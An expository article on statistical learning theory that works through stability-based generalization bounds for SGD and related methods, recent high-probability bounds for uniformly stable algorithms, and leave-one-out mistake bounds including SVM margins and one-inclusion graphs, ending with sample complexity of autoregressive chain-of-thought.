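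Without smoothness, a step that both runs take on the same observation can move them further apart, even when the loss is convex. The slope of the absolute error is 1 or −1 however small the error is. If the runs are at 5.9 and 6.1 and both use the observation 6 with a step of 0.5, they move to 6.4 and 5.6, and the distance between them grows from 0.2 to 0.8. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) cites separate stability results for non-smooth convex losses.

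### Non-convex losses

The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights. Two training runs on either side of a peak can move down opposite slopes, so each step they take on the same example can multiply the distance between their weights by up to 1 + αM, where α is the step size and M bounds the curvature of the loss. With M = 1 and α = 0.1, a hundred such steps could multiply the distance by nearly 14,000. If the step size is instead 0.1/t at step t, the factor is at most about 1.7.

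Hardt and colleagues therefore assume steps of at most c/t. They also use the fact that the runs are identical until they first reach the example that differs. The probability that this happens within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, so the runs usually begin to separate only after the steps have become small. For a loss between 0 and 1, the result is

γ ≤ [(1 + 1/(Mc))/(n − 1)] × (2cL²)^(1/(Mc + 1)) × T^(Mc/(Mc + 1)).

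With M = c = L = 1, n = 10,000 and ten passes, the non-convex bound is 0.089, while the convex bound for the same steps is 0.0024. If M is 10, the non-convex bound rises to 4.1, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. A squared penalty helps by offsetting part of M, and capping gradient length helps by lowering L.

Steps that shrink like 1/t are also unusual in practice because they make training slow. Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, trained an image classifier with steps proportional to 1/t and to 1/√t, and the 1/√t steps gave faster training and higher accuracy. They also prove a bound that allows steps of order 1/√t for some networks in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. In these networks, only the direction of the weights affects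 the predicted label, and this direction can change as slowly as with steps of order 1/t. The bound requires noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half the lowest achievable risk.

### Momentum, several machines and flat minima

Momentum adds a fraction m of the previous movement to each new step, which often speeds up training. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, bound the average squared distance between the two runs for smooth convex losses. Momentum increases their bound on the distance by a factor of order 1/(1 − m)^1.5, which is about 32 for m = 0.9. Part of this increase comes from larger steps, since each gradient eventually moves the parameters ten times as far. If we cut the step size to a tenth to compensate, their formula after ten passes gives a value about 2.6 times as large as without momentum,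 assuming the same training losses along the way.

Lei and colleagues' bound grows only polynomially, even with changing momentum. It averages over samples and applies to a method that uses one random example at a time. Attia and Koren had earlier constructed a smooth convex problem on which Nesterov's accelerated method, whose momentum increases over time, becomes unstable exponentially fast. Their result seemed to conflict with the polynomial bound, but it concerns the worst pair of samples and a method that uses the whole data set at every step.

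*Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies m machines that each hold n examples and repeatedly average their parameters with their neighbours'. Its generalization bound uses the total number of examples, mn, in place of n. A second term measures the disagreement between machines. With a constant step size α, this term is of order α²T after T steps, so more data won't reduce it unless the step size also shrinks.

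Another idea is to look for a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the training loss. Many experiments have linked flat minima to better generalization. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) shows that flatness alone doesn't guarantee good performance on new data, even for smooth convex losses.

Their example extends the earlier problem in which each example hides a random half of the coordinates. The loss is now zero for any proposal within a distance ρ of the origin, measured in the visible coordinates and one extra coordinate that is never hidden. If a coordinate is hidden in every training example, a proposal at distance 1 along it is a flat minimum, because that proposal and everything within ρ of it have zero training error. But that coordinate is visible in a new example half the time, so the proposal's risk is (1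 − ρ)²/4 however many training examples there are. A proposal at distance ρ along the extra coordinate has zero risk but is a sharp minimum, because any step further out raises the loss.

Algorithms that search for flat minima can fail in a similar way. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at a point a distance r uphill from the current parameters. For problems where some model has zero loss, Schliserman and colleagues use stability to prove that the method's risk after n steps on n examples is at most of order 1/n + r²n. Ordinary gradient descent achieves 1/n, so the extra term is negligible only if r is well below 1/n. They also construct problems on which the method's actual risk stays high. These problems need more than 2ⁿ parameters, over a billion for 30 examples, and the analysis covers only convex losses, so the results don't mean that these methods perform worse on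 ordinary neural networks.

### Unstable algorithms

*Stability (learning theory)* notes that minimising training error can lack uniform stability even with only two models to choose from. One example is the majority rule near a tie.

Sparse feature selection methods, such as the lasso, have the same problem with inputs. Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, that are equal in every training example except one, where A is 1.01 and B is 1. If the fitted prediction for that example is slightly too low, A fits the labels slightly better for the same penalty, so A gets all the weight. Replacing that example with one where the two values are swapped moves all the weight to B. The prediction for a new point with A = 1 and B = −1 then changes sign, however large the sample is.

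Ridge regression avoids this by splitting the weight between the two inputs, because it penalises the squares of the weights. If the two weights must add up to 1, their squares add up to 1 when one input has all the weight, but to only ½ when the weight is split equally. The lasso penalises the absolute values, which add up to 1 either way. Its penalty isn't strongly convex, so the earlier proof doesn't apply to it. Bagging can also make such switches less abrupt.

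Fitting noisy labels perfectly causes instability for a different reason. If 10% of labels are random errors that no model can predict, every model has a risk of at least 10%. An algorithm with zero training error then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its risk and its training error. Since the expected gap is at most γ, γ must be at least 0.1 at any sample size. Ma and colleagues use the same reasoning to justify their lower limit on the training loss. An algorithm that fits noisy labels perfectly may still predict well, with a risk only slightly above 10%, but uniform stability can't explain why.

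### Large neural networks

Large networks can often fit random labels. If a training procedure reaches zero training error on coin-flip labels, the trained network's risk is still 50%, so the gap between risk and training error is 50 percentage points and γ must be at least 0.5. Uniform stability covers every possible sample, so the same constant applies when the labels are accurate, even if the gap is then tiny.

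The constants L and M in the proofs can also be very large, because they must hold for all parameters that training could reach, and in a deep network each layer can magnify the changes made by the layers before it. If each of 20 layers magnifies a change by a factor of 1.5, the total factor is about 3,300, and the bounds contain L². *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) also notes that such bounds can be sensitive to smoothness, step sizes and the number of steps, and instead uses quantities that depend on the path of training.

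Averaged notions of stability avoid the objection about random labels because they can vary with the data distribution. For instance, Lei and colleagues prove a bound for momentum that depends on the losses during training, so it is smaller when the data are easy to fit. However, the bound applies only to convex losses, which excludes most neural networks.

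## Bounds that hold with high probability

Stability limits the average gap between risk and training error, but someone with a single sample needs to know how large the gap could be on that sample. The rule that always predicts 0, for example, has an expected gap of zero. But on the running sample 2, 4, 6, 12, its training error is 50, while its risk in the earlier example is 69, so the gap is 19. Other samples have negative gaps, which cancel the positive ones in the average.

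Markov's inequality gives a crude bound for one sample. If the absolute gap averages 0.01, it can exceed 1 in at most 1% of samples. In general, the absolute gap is at most 1/δ times its average for all but a fraction δ of samples. Wang and colleagues list several earlier results with this factor for training spread over many machines, and replace it with log(1/δ), which is 4.6 instead of 100 when δ = 0.01. Their derivation of the older factor isn't quite valid, because it uses the expected gap, in which positive and negative gaps can cancel, and Markov's inequality needs the average absolute gap.

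### McDiarmid's inequality

Let f be a function of n independent observations, and suppose that replacing observation i never changes f by more than cᵢ, whatever the other observations are. McDiarmid's inequality states that, for any t > 0,

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

The proof tracks the conditional expectation of f as the observations are revealed one at a time. Observation i can move this expectation only within a range of width cᵢ, so it multiplies the average of exp(s(f − E[f])) by at most exp(s²cᵢ²/8), for any s > 0. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability by exp(−st + s²Σcᵢ²/8), and choosing s = 4t/Σcᵢ² gives the result.

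For example, replacing one draw changes the number of distinct values in a sample by at most 1. With a hundred draws, the probability that this number exceeds its mean by 20 or more is at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.0003. The earlier variance bound of n/4 gives a weaker limit of about 0.06.

Bousquet and Elisseeff applied the inequality to the generalisation gap. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M. Replacing one example changes the risk by at most γ. It changes the training error by at most γ + M/n, because the loss on each shared example changes by at most γ and the replaced example contributes at most M/n. So each cᵢ is 2γ + M/n. The expected gap is at most γ, and therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

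risk ≤ training error + γ + (2nγ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Their theorem uses the removal constant β, with 2β in place of γ. They also prove a version for the leave-one-out error, where the only difference is that the first term is β instead of 2β. For a very stable algorithm, the n extra fits needed to compute the leave-one-out error therefore hardly improve the guarantee.

The main stability term is γ√(2n ln(1/δ)). If γ = 1/n, it shrinks like 1/√n, as fast as the sampling error. But if γ = 1/√n, it equals √(2 ln(1/δ)) at every sample size. For δ = 0.01 this is 3.03, which makes the bound useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. This case matters because γ is of order 1/√n when penalised fitting balances the error from the penalty against the error from instability.

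The extra factor of √n arises because the proof adds the possible change in the risk to the possible change in the training error, although the two often cancel. Suppose each example contains a coin flip, and the fitted model's loss at every point is ½ + γ(H − T)/2, cut off at 0 and 1, where H and T are the numbers of heads and tails in the sample. With 10,000 flips and γ = 0.001, H and T typically differ by about 100, so the risk varies by about 0.05 from sample to sample. The training error changes by the same amount, so the gap between the two is always zero.

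### From √n to log n

No one improved on this dependence on γ for sixteen years, until Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reduced the stability term to order √(γM log(1/δ)). They also showed that the mean squared gap is at most of order γ² + M²/n. The typical gap is therefore at most of order γ + M/√n, which suggested that the stability term in a high-probability bound might also be proportional to γ.

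Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, proved such a bound, with a stability term of order γ log n log(n/δ). Later that year, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, improved this to γ log n log(1/δ) and asked whether the remaining log n was necessary. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved in August that it isn't. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most a constant times

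γ log(1/δ) + M√(log(1/δ)/n).

The table compares the rates for n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.01, with every constant set to 1. Each total includes the sampling term, 0.021.

| Date | Stability term | Total for γ = 0.01 | Total for γ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | γ√(n log(1/δ)) | 2.17 | 0.043 |
| 2018 | √(γM log(1/δ)) | 0.24 | 0.043 |
| February 2019 | γ log n log(n/δ) | 1.29 | 0.034 |
| October 2019 | γ log n log(1/δ) | 0.45 | 0.026 |
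| August 2026 | γ log(1/δ) | 0.068 | 0.022 |

Logarithmic factors can matter a great deal at realistic sample sizes. When γ = 1/√n, the February 2019 rate is smaller than the 2018 rate only above about 6.8 billion examples.

### How the proof removes the last logarithm

The proof starts from a reduction that Bousquet and colleagues introduced. For each training example zᵢ, we fit the model with a fresh draw in its place and subtract the model's loss at zᵢ from its risk. Let gᵢ be the average of this difference over the fresh draw. The model is fitted without zᵢ, so gᵢ averages zero over zᵢ, whatever the other examples are. Putting zᵢ back changes the risk and the loss by at most γ each, so the sum of the gᵢ is within 2nγ of n times the gap between risk and training error.

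The next step is to separate the part of gᵢ that depends only on zᵢ, which is the average of gᵢ over all the other examples. These parts are independent, have mean zero and are never larger than M. By McDiarmid's inequality, their sum is of order M√(n log(1/δ)), and dividing by n gives the sampling term.

The remainder hᵢ averages zero over zᵢ when the other examples are fixed, and over the other examples when zᵢ is fixed. It therefore contains only interactions between zᵢ and the rest of the sample. Replacing any one of the other examples changes hᵢ by at most b = 2γ.

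Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen first bound the sum of the hᵢ when each observation is a random sign, +1 or −1. Each hᵢ is then the sign of observation i times a quantity qᵢ that depends only on the other signs. Let F be the sum of the hᵢ and let t = 0.134/(nb). If the average of exp(t|F|) is below the same constant for every n, Markov's inequality implies that |F| exceeds a multiple of nb log(1/δ) in at most a fraction δ of samples. Dividing by n gives the stability term, γ log(1/δ).

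To bound this exponential, they use the inequality eˣ ≤ √(1 + 2x) × exp(4x²), which holds for x between −¼ and ¼. This leaves a product of the factors 1 + 2thᵢ and an exponential of the sum of the hᵢ². The Efron–Stein inequality bounds the average of the squares, and McDiarmid's inequality bounds their fluctuations.

The average of the product equals the expected number of strings of n signs that a certain random rule leaves unchanged. The rule maps each string to a string of the same length. For each position i, it draws one random number, which it uses for every string, and outputs a plus with probability (1 + 2tqᵢ)/2. If every qᵢ were zero, each of the 2ⁿ strings would have probability 1/2ⁿ of staying unchanged, so the expected number would be 1.

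The expected number of unchanged strings is below 6.5 for every n. Suppose one string stays unchanged. A second string that differs from it in s positions can also stay unchanged only if the random number for each of those positions falls in an interval whose length is at most proportional to (s − 1)/n. These intervals are so short that the expected number of further unchanged strings is less than 2, even though there are 2ⁿ − 1 candidates. Bousquet and colleagues had instead divided the examples into smaller and smaller blocks and added up the contributions from about log₂ n levels, or 14 for 10,000 examples.

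The proof extends the result to other distributions by drawing a second sample and flipping a coin for each position to decide which of the two observations to use. The two observations are exchangeable, so this leaves the distribution unchanged. Once both samples are fixed, only the coin flips are random. The result for signs then almost applies, except that one of the two averages is no longer exactly zero, because averaging over coin flips differs from averaging over the original distribution. Applying McDiarmid's inequality again shows that the correction is no larger in order than the main term.

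### A stable learner that reaches the bound

An upper bound of this form could still be too pessimistic for real learning algorithms. Bousquet and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for sums like that of the gᵢ, but their example involved quantities as large as nγ, so it didn't come from an algorithm with a bounded loss. In *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Liu and Lu (2020) constructed a stable algorithm with a gap of order γ + M/√n, but only with constant probability, which left open how the gap grows as δ shrinks.

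Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, first explains why an obvious construction fails. Suppose each example has one feature, a random sign, and T is the sum of these signs over the sample. The learner lowers its loss by γT on examples with a plus and raises it by γT on those with a minus. The training error falls by γT²/n and the risk stays the same. With probability about δ, T is as large as √(n log(1/δ)), so the gap reaches the desired γ log(1/δ). But the loss must then change by γ√(n log(1/δ)). For n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this is 2.1, too much for a loss between 0 and 1. Clipping the loss to this range removes the effect exactly where the stability term would start to exceed the sampling term.

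Dewasurendra's learner uses a huge number of independent random features instead. It gives a feature zero weight until the sum of the feature's signs over the sample passes a high threshold. Beyond that, the weight rises by γ/2 for each unit of the sum, up to a cap. Replacing an example changes each sum by at most 2, so each weight changes by at most γ. The loss depends on the largest weighted features rather than on the total over all features, so the learner remains stable however many features there are.

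In rare samples, one feature's sum reaches n/4, so at least 62.5% of the training examples have a plus for that feature. The learner then gives a lower loss to examples with a plus. This reduces the training error by an amount proportional to the cap, but a new example has a plus only half the time, so the risk doesn't change. A gap of order γ log(1/δ) requires a cap of only that order, whereas the failed construction needed a change of order γ√(n log(1/δ)).

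With 4,096 examples, the probability that any single feature shows such an imbalance is about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁸, so the construction needs about 10⁵⁵ features for an imbalance to occur often enough. The features come in groups, each with a cap four times the previous one, and groups with larger caps produce rarer events. A single learner therefore reaches the upper bound, up to a constant factor, at all confidence levels down to δ = e⁻ᶜⁿ for some constant c.

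This learner is impractical, but it shows that no proof using only γ and M can improve the rate. Dewasurendra notes that convexity or a fixed, small number of features might allow smaller gaps. In November 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gave another construction in *Algorithmic Stability I*. It covers every sample size and every δ up to 1/e, and it needs at most 2ⁿ possible observations because the features are only pairwise independent.

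### Gradients, excess risk and unbounded losses

The same November paper extends the upper bound from losses to gradients. When a loss isn't convex, training often stops at a point where the gradient of the training error is small, but this doesn't guarantee that the gradient of the risk is small. If replacing one example changes the gradient at any test point by at most γ, the distance between the gradients of the training error and the risk has a bound of the same form, with constants that don't depend on the number of parameters.

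The extension also allows some examples to matter more than others, by using the root mean square of their individual limits instead of the largest. Suppose replacing any of 100 examples can change the gradient by 0.01, and replacing any of the other 9,900 can change it by only 0.0001. The root mean square is about 0.001, or about a tenth of the largest limit. For randomised algorithms, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen require stability only in root mean square over the algorithm's random choices, and they bound the gap in the same sense.

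Their sampling term depends on the variance of the fitted model's loss instead of on M alone. This helps with excess risk, the amount by which a model's risk exceeds the lowest risk in its class. When a model is nearly as good as the best one, the two often have similar losses on each example, so the difference between their losses varies little. Suppose the variance of this difference is at most B times the excess risk x. The sampling error is then about √(Bx log(1/δ)/n), which can be as large as x only when x is at most B log(1/δ)/n. The excess risk can therefore shrink like 1/n, even though the sampling error of a typical loss shrinks only like 1/√n.

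For strongly convex losses, minimising the training error gives an expected excess risk of order L²/(λn). Markov's inequality multiplies this by 1/δ, which is 100 for δ = 0.01. In 2021 Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy reduced the factor to log n log(1/δ), or 42 for 10,000 examples. The November result reduces it further, to log(1/δ), or 4.6. An algorithm that only approximately minimises the training error adds error of its own. For the version of gradient descent that Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen analyse, this extra error is of order L²/(λ√T) after T steps, so matching the 1/n rate takes about n² steps, or 100 million for 10,000 examples.

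Even faster rates are possible if the excess risk is at most a constant times the squared gradient of the risk. A gradient error of order 1/n then gives an excess risk of order 1/n². This rate also requires γ and the training gradient to be of order 1/n, and the gradients of individual examples to vary very little near the best model.

All the bounds on the gap in losses assume that the loss can't exceed M. Squared error has no such limit when the observations are unbounded, and a single extreme observation may change the fitted model by any amount. Dewasurendra describes a 2026 result by Qianqian Lei and co-authors that replaces the fixed limit on each change with a random one that has finite moments. The bound on the probability of a large gap then has one part that shrinks exponentially with the gap's size and another that shrinks only like a power of it, to allow for rare extreme observations.

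### What the bounds give in practice

The August theorem first bounds the average pth power of the gap, for every p ≥ 2, and then applies Markov's inequality to that power. With p = ln(e²/δ), the result is

gap ≤ e × [33γ ln(e²/δ) + M√(2 ln(e²/δ)/n)].

The table gives the bounds with their published constants for n = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.01. The October 2019 values come from converting that paper's bound on powers in the same way. The November values use a variance of ¼, the largest possible for a loss between 0 and 1.

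| Bound | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 3.06 | 0.046 |
| October 2019 | 86 | 1.13 |
| August 2026 | 6.02 | 0.158 |
| November 2026 | 5.58 | 0.084 |

For γ = 0.01, none of these bounds is informative, although the August rate without constants was 0.068. For γ = 0.0001, the 2002 bound is the smallest. It limits the gap in only one direction, but a two-sided version is still just 0.049. At this sample size and confidence level, the 2002 bound is about 0.015 + 304γ and the August bound about 0.099 + 593γ, so the 2002 bound is smaller for every γ. The November bound can be smaller than the 2002 bound if γ is below about 0.00005 and the fitted model's loss hardly varies, but that variance depends on the unknown distribution.

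The lower bounds don't show how much of this is slack. The November construction guarantees a gap of only 0.00026 for γ = 0.01, because its constant is 1/256. A fixed rule that is wrong half the time has a gap of at least 0.012 in about 1% of samples. The worst-case gap for γ = 0.01 is therefore between 0.012 and 1.

The new bounds are better for large samples when γ shrinks more slowly than 1/n. If γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.01, the August bound falls below the 2002 bound at about 39,000 examples and below 1 at about 363,000. With a million examples, the August bound is 0.60 and the 2002 bound is 3.04. If γ = 1/n, however, the 2002 bound is smaller at every sample size, because both bounds shrink like 1/√n and the 2002 bound has the smaller constant.

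In the earlier example of penalised fitting, with L = 1 and ‖w*‖ = 1, γ = 0.01 corresponds to a penalty of λ = 0.02, which gave the best trade-off on average. Reducing γ to 0.0001 requires λ = 2, and the penalty alone can then raise the loss by as much as 1. If we choose λ to minimise the sum of this increase and the stability term, the total for 10,000 examples is 0.35 with the 2002 bound and 0.49 with the August bound. For a million examples, the totals are 0.11 and 0.049.

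These bounds also require a proved value of γ, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that uniform stability can be too strong a condition for large non-convex models. Holding out 1,000 of the 10,000 examples as a test set removes the need for γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the risk of the model trained on the other 9,000 exceeds its test error by at most 0.048 with 99% probability, however unstable the algorithm is.

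## Bounding risk by counting leave-one-out mistakes

Holding out a test set makes γ unnecessary but leaves less data for training. We can avoid γ and still train on every example if we can prove that the learning rule makes only a few leave-one-out mistakes on every possible sample. Its expected risk must then be small, even if it isn't uniformly stable.

### A pool of n + 1 examples

Put the n training examples and one new test example into a single pool. Suppose a symmetric algorithm never makes more than M leave-one-out mistakes on a pool of this size. Because the examples are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the test example. The algorithm therefore gets the test example wrong with probability at most M/(n + 1), and averaging over all pools gives

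E[risk] ≤ M/(n + 1).

The leave-one-out error is almost unbiased for the same reason. It is estimated from one sample, whereas M is proved for all samples, so we can use M without running any leave-one-out tests. Applying the same symmetry to the sizes of the errors instead of their number gives prediction intervals.

For example, suppose each input is a number, and the correct label is "yes" at or above some unknown threshold. The algorithm predicts "yes" from the smallest "yes" example upward and "no" below it. If it has seen no "yes" examples, it always predicts "no". In the pool 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, the last three numbers have the label "yes". If we leave out the 5, the algorithm predicts "yes" only from 8 upward, so it gets the 5 wrong. If we leave out any other number, it predicts "yes" from 5 upward and gets that number right.

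Only the smallest "yes" example can cause a mistake, so M = 1 and the expected risk is at most 1/(n + 1), or 1% for n = 99. The bound is nearly exact. If the inputs have a continuous distribution and a fraction p of them are labeled "yes", the expected risk is (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹)/(n + 1). Yet γ is 1 for this rule at every sample size.

The argument also works for losses between 0 and 1. Suppose the labels are heights on a curve that never falls and stays between 0 and 1. The algorithm predicts the height of the nearest example to the left, or 0 if there is none. When we leave out an example, the absolute error on it is the curve's rise from the previous example. These rises add up to at most 1, so the expected absolute error is at most 1/(n + 1).

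### Support vectors and margins

When a boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, a hard-margin support vector machine chooses the one farthest from the nearest examples. The examples that determine its position are the support vectors. *Span error bound for weighted SVM with applications in hyperparameter selection* notes that the machine classifies all the other examples correctly and that removing one of them doesn't change the boundary. A leave-one-out mistake can therefore occur only when the removed example is a support vector. If 40 of 1,000 examples are support vectors, the leave-one-out error is at most 4%.

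Even this count can be too high, because removing one of two identical support vectors changes nothing. *Hyperplane bounds for neural feature mappings* (2022) therefore counts only the essential support vectors, those that we can't leave out of the formula for the boundary.

For data that no boundary separates perfectly, *Model Selection for Support Vector Machine Classification* bounds the leave-one-out error by the fraction of support vectors plus the training error. With the hinge loss, the fraction of support vectors alone bounds the leave-one-out error, because every misclassified training example is a support vector.

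Unlike M for the threshold rule, the 40 comes from a single sample. It limits the leave-one-out error on that sample, but the bound on expected risk requires the average number of support vectors over all samples. The margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, gives a limit that we know in advance. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (Raginsky and Recht, 2026) derives this limit without assuming anything about how the data arose.

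Let each label yᵢ be 1 or −1. The machine finds the shortest weight vector w for which every example has a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This vector has the form w = Σ βᵢyᵢxᵢ, where the coefficients βᵢ are positive only for support vectors and add up to ‖w‖². Now leave out example i, and let w⁻ be the new weights. Let s be the amount by which the example's score under w⁻ falls short of 1, or zero if it doesn't. Putting the example back must raise its score by at least s, which requires longer weights:

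s²/‖xᵢ‖² ≤ ‖w‖² − ‖w⁻‖² ≤ βᵢ²‖xᵢ‖².

The second inequality comes from the dual problem, which finds the coefficients βᵢ. Together the two inequalities give s ≤ βᵢ‖xᵢ‖². If no input is longer than R, the shortfalls for all n examples add up to at most R²‖w‖². A mistake requires a shortfall of at least 1, and the margin is 1/‖w‖, so

number of leave-one-out mistakes ≤ (R/margin)².

With R = 1 and a margin of 0.2, there are at most 25 mistakes, regardless of the number of examples or input variables. For 1,000 examples, the leave-one-out error is therefore at most 2.5%.

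The argument uses probability only in its last step. If some fixed boundary separates all possible examples with a margin of at least 0.2, then every sample has at least that margin, and the expected risk after training on 999 examples is at most 2.5%. Raginsky and Recht trace the argument to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis and note that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

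### The one-inclusion graph

In 1988 David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth found a predictor with few leave-one-out mistakes for every class of yes/no rules with finite VC dimension. They assumed that some rule in the class labels all the examples correctly.

Their predictor lists every way that rules in the class can label the n + 1 inputs in the pool, including the test input. Each labelling is a vertex of a graph, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at exactly one input. When we hide one label, at most two labellings fit the remaining labels. If only one fits, it gives the prediction. If two fit, an edge joins them, and the predictor uses the labelling that the edge points to. It assigns the edge directions without looking at the labels.

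For thresholds on three numbers in increasing order, with N for "no" and Y for "yes", the graph is a line:

NNN — NNY — NYY — YYY

Suppose every edge points left, towards the labelling with fewer Ys, and the correct labelling is NYY.

| Number left out | Labellings that fit the other two | Prediction | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | NYY, YYY | N | N |
| Second | NNY, NYY | N | Y |
| Third | NYY | Y | Y |

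The single mistake corresponds to the edge that points away from NYY. With these directions, the predictor is the earlier threshold rule. If both of NYY's edges pointed away from it, the predictor would make two mistakes.

In general, the number of leave-one-out mistakes equals the number of edges that point away from the correct labelling. *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) observes that every deterministic rule for predicting the hidden label amounts to choosing a direction for each edge. The best predictor therefore minimises the largest number of edges that point away from any one vertex.

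This number is never more than d. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that any group of vertices has at most d times as many edges among them as vertices. A standard result about network flows then shows that we can direct the edges so that at most d point away from any vertex. The expected risk is therefore at most d/(n + 1). The usual bound for an arbitrary rule with zero training error has an extra factor of log(n/d).

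However, the method isn't practical. With d = 10 and 10,000 training examples, the graph can have about 3 × 10³³ vertices, and each new test input requires a new graph.

The graph also works with more than two labels. An edge can then join more than two labellings, and its direction picks one of them. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz show that the resulting predictor's worst-case error is within a factor of two of the lowest possible, and that choosing a rule from the class can be much worse.

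Suppose a hidden set A contains 50 of 100 inputs, and all the examples come from outside A. Inputs in A have the whole set A as their label, and the others have the label "none". After ten different examples, an algorithm that must choose a rule from the class has to guess which 50 inputs form A. Even if it chooses only from the 90 inputs it hasn't seen, its guess includes on average 22 of the 50 inputs outside A, so its risk is about 44%.

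A better algorithm predicts "none" everywhere until a label identifies A. It makes at most one leave-one-out mistake, and only if the pool contains exactly one member of A. Its expected risk is therefore at most 1/(n + 1) for any distribution, and in this example the risk is zero.

### Good on average, poor on rare samples

Markov's inequality turns the bound on average risk into a bound of d/((n + 1)δ) that holds for all but a fraction δ of samples. For the threshold rule with 99 examples and δ = 0.01, this bound is 100%, but the rule's risk exceeds 4.5% in at most 1% of samples. In 2004 Warmuth conjectured that the one-inclusion graph always gives a bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/n. Aden-Ali and colleagues disproved this in 2022.

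Their proof considers rules that answer "yes" for at most one input, a class with VC dimension 1. Let the inputs be the numbers from 1 to 2n, all equally likely, and let the correct label always be "no". For simplicity, suppose the sample contains n different numbers.

Each possible sample has a remainder, which is what is left when the sum of its numbers is divided by 2n + 1. The construction uses the remainder that occurs most often across all possible samples. If a sample has that remainder, the predictor answers "yes" for every number not in the sample; otherwise, it answers "no" for every number.

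This predictor makes at most one leave-one-out mistake on any pool of n + 1 numbers. Leaving out a different number changes the total by at least 1 and at most 2n − 1, so each of the n + 1 training samples has a different remainder, and at most one can have the chosen remainder. The expected risk is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), and the learning algorithm that produces this predictor is as good as any other by the usual criterion.

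There are 2n + 1 possible remainders, so the most common one accounts for at least 1/(2n + 1) of all samples. With 100 examples, at least one sample in 201 leads to a predictor that is wrong for half of all inputs. For δ = 1/201, the conjectured rate is about 6%, ignoring constants. The predictor is unstable, since replacing one training example can raise the risk from 0 to 50%.

The full theorem covers many common classes, including intervals on a line and half-planes. For each class, some choice of directions keeps the number of mistakes within the limit of order d but has a risk of at least a constant times d/(nδ) in a fraction δ of samples. Markov's inequality therefore gives the best possible bound, apart from the constant.

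### Restoring the guarantee with a vote

An older remedy is to split the sample into about log(1/δ) parts, train a predictor on each, and keep the one that does best on held-out examples. Each predictor has less training data, so the bound is of order (d/n) log(1/δ), where the logarithm multiplies d instead of being added to it.

Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, found a better method. (PAC, "probably approximately correct", refers to guarantees of low risk with high probability.) They train one predictor on the first n/4 examples, another on the first n/4 + 1, and so on up to n − 1, then take a majority vote. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the vote is at most

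9.64 × (d + ln(2/δ))/n.

For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 1.5%, compared with 10% from Markov's inequality. For δ = 0.001, it rises only to 1.7%, while Markov's inequality gives almost 100%.

The proof uses the order of the examples. A predictor trained on the first t examples hasn't seen the next one, so that example is a fair test of it. If the predictors had a high average risk, they would almost certainly make many mistakes on these tests.

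To show that they don't, we fix all the examples after the first t + 1 and treat the order of those t + 1 as unknown. Each is equally likely to have come last, so the probability of a mistake when testing on the last one is at most M/(t + 1), whatever happened in the later tests. Adding up these bounds from t = n/4 to n gives about M ln 4, or 1.4M. Starting from the first example would give about M ln n, which is 9.2M for 10,000 examples.

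Each limit holds regardless of the later test results, so the total number of mistakes rarely exceeds a constant times M + log(1/δ). The majority vote is wrong only when at least half the predictors are wrong, so its risk is at most twice their average risk.

Steve Hanneke reached the optimal rate for yes/no rules in 2016 by combining many rules with zero training error, and Kasper Green Larsen showed in 2022 that bagging also achieves it. Both proofs have very large constants and rely on minimising training error, which can fail with many labels, as in the hidden-set example. Aden-Ali and colleagues need only a symmetric predictor and a limit on its leave-one-out mistakes, so their method also works with many labels and for predicting numbers. It still requires the one-inclusion graph for a general class, and the vote adds thousands more predictors.

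### Learning to generate text step by step

*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, July 2026) applies this conversion to the step-by-step reasoning that language models write. In the theory, a fixed rule uses the prompt and the text so far to choose the next token (a word or part of one), and repeats this until a stopping condition is met. The training examples are complete texts, and a single wrong token makes the whole prediction wrong.

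The same rule chooses every token, so a longer training text gives more information about the rule. Longer texts therefore may not require more examples, even though they leave more room for mistakes. If each token had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 63% of 100-token texts would contain a mistake.

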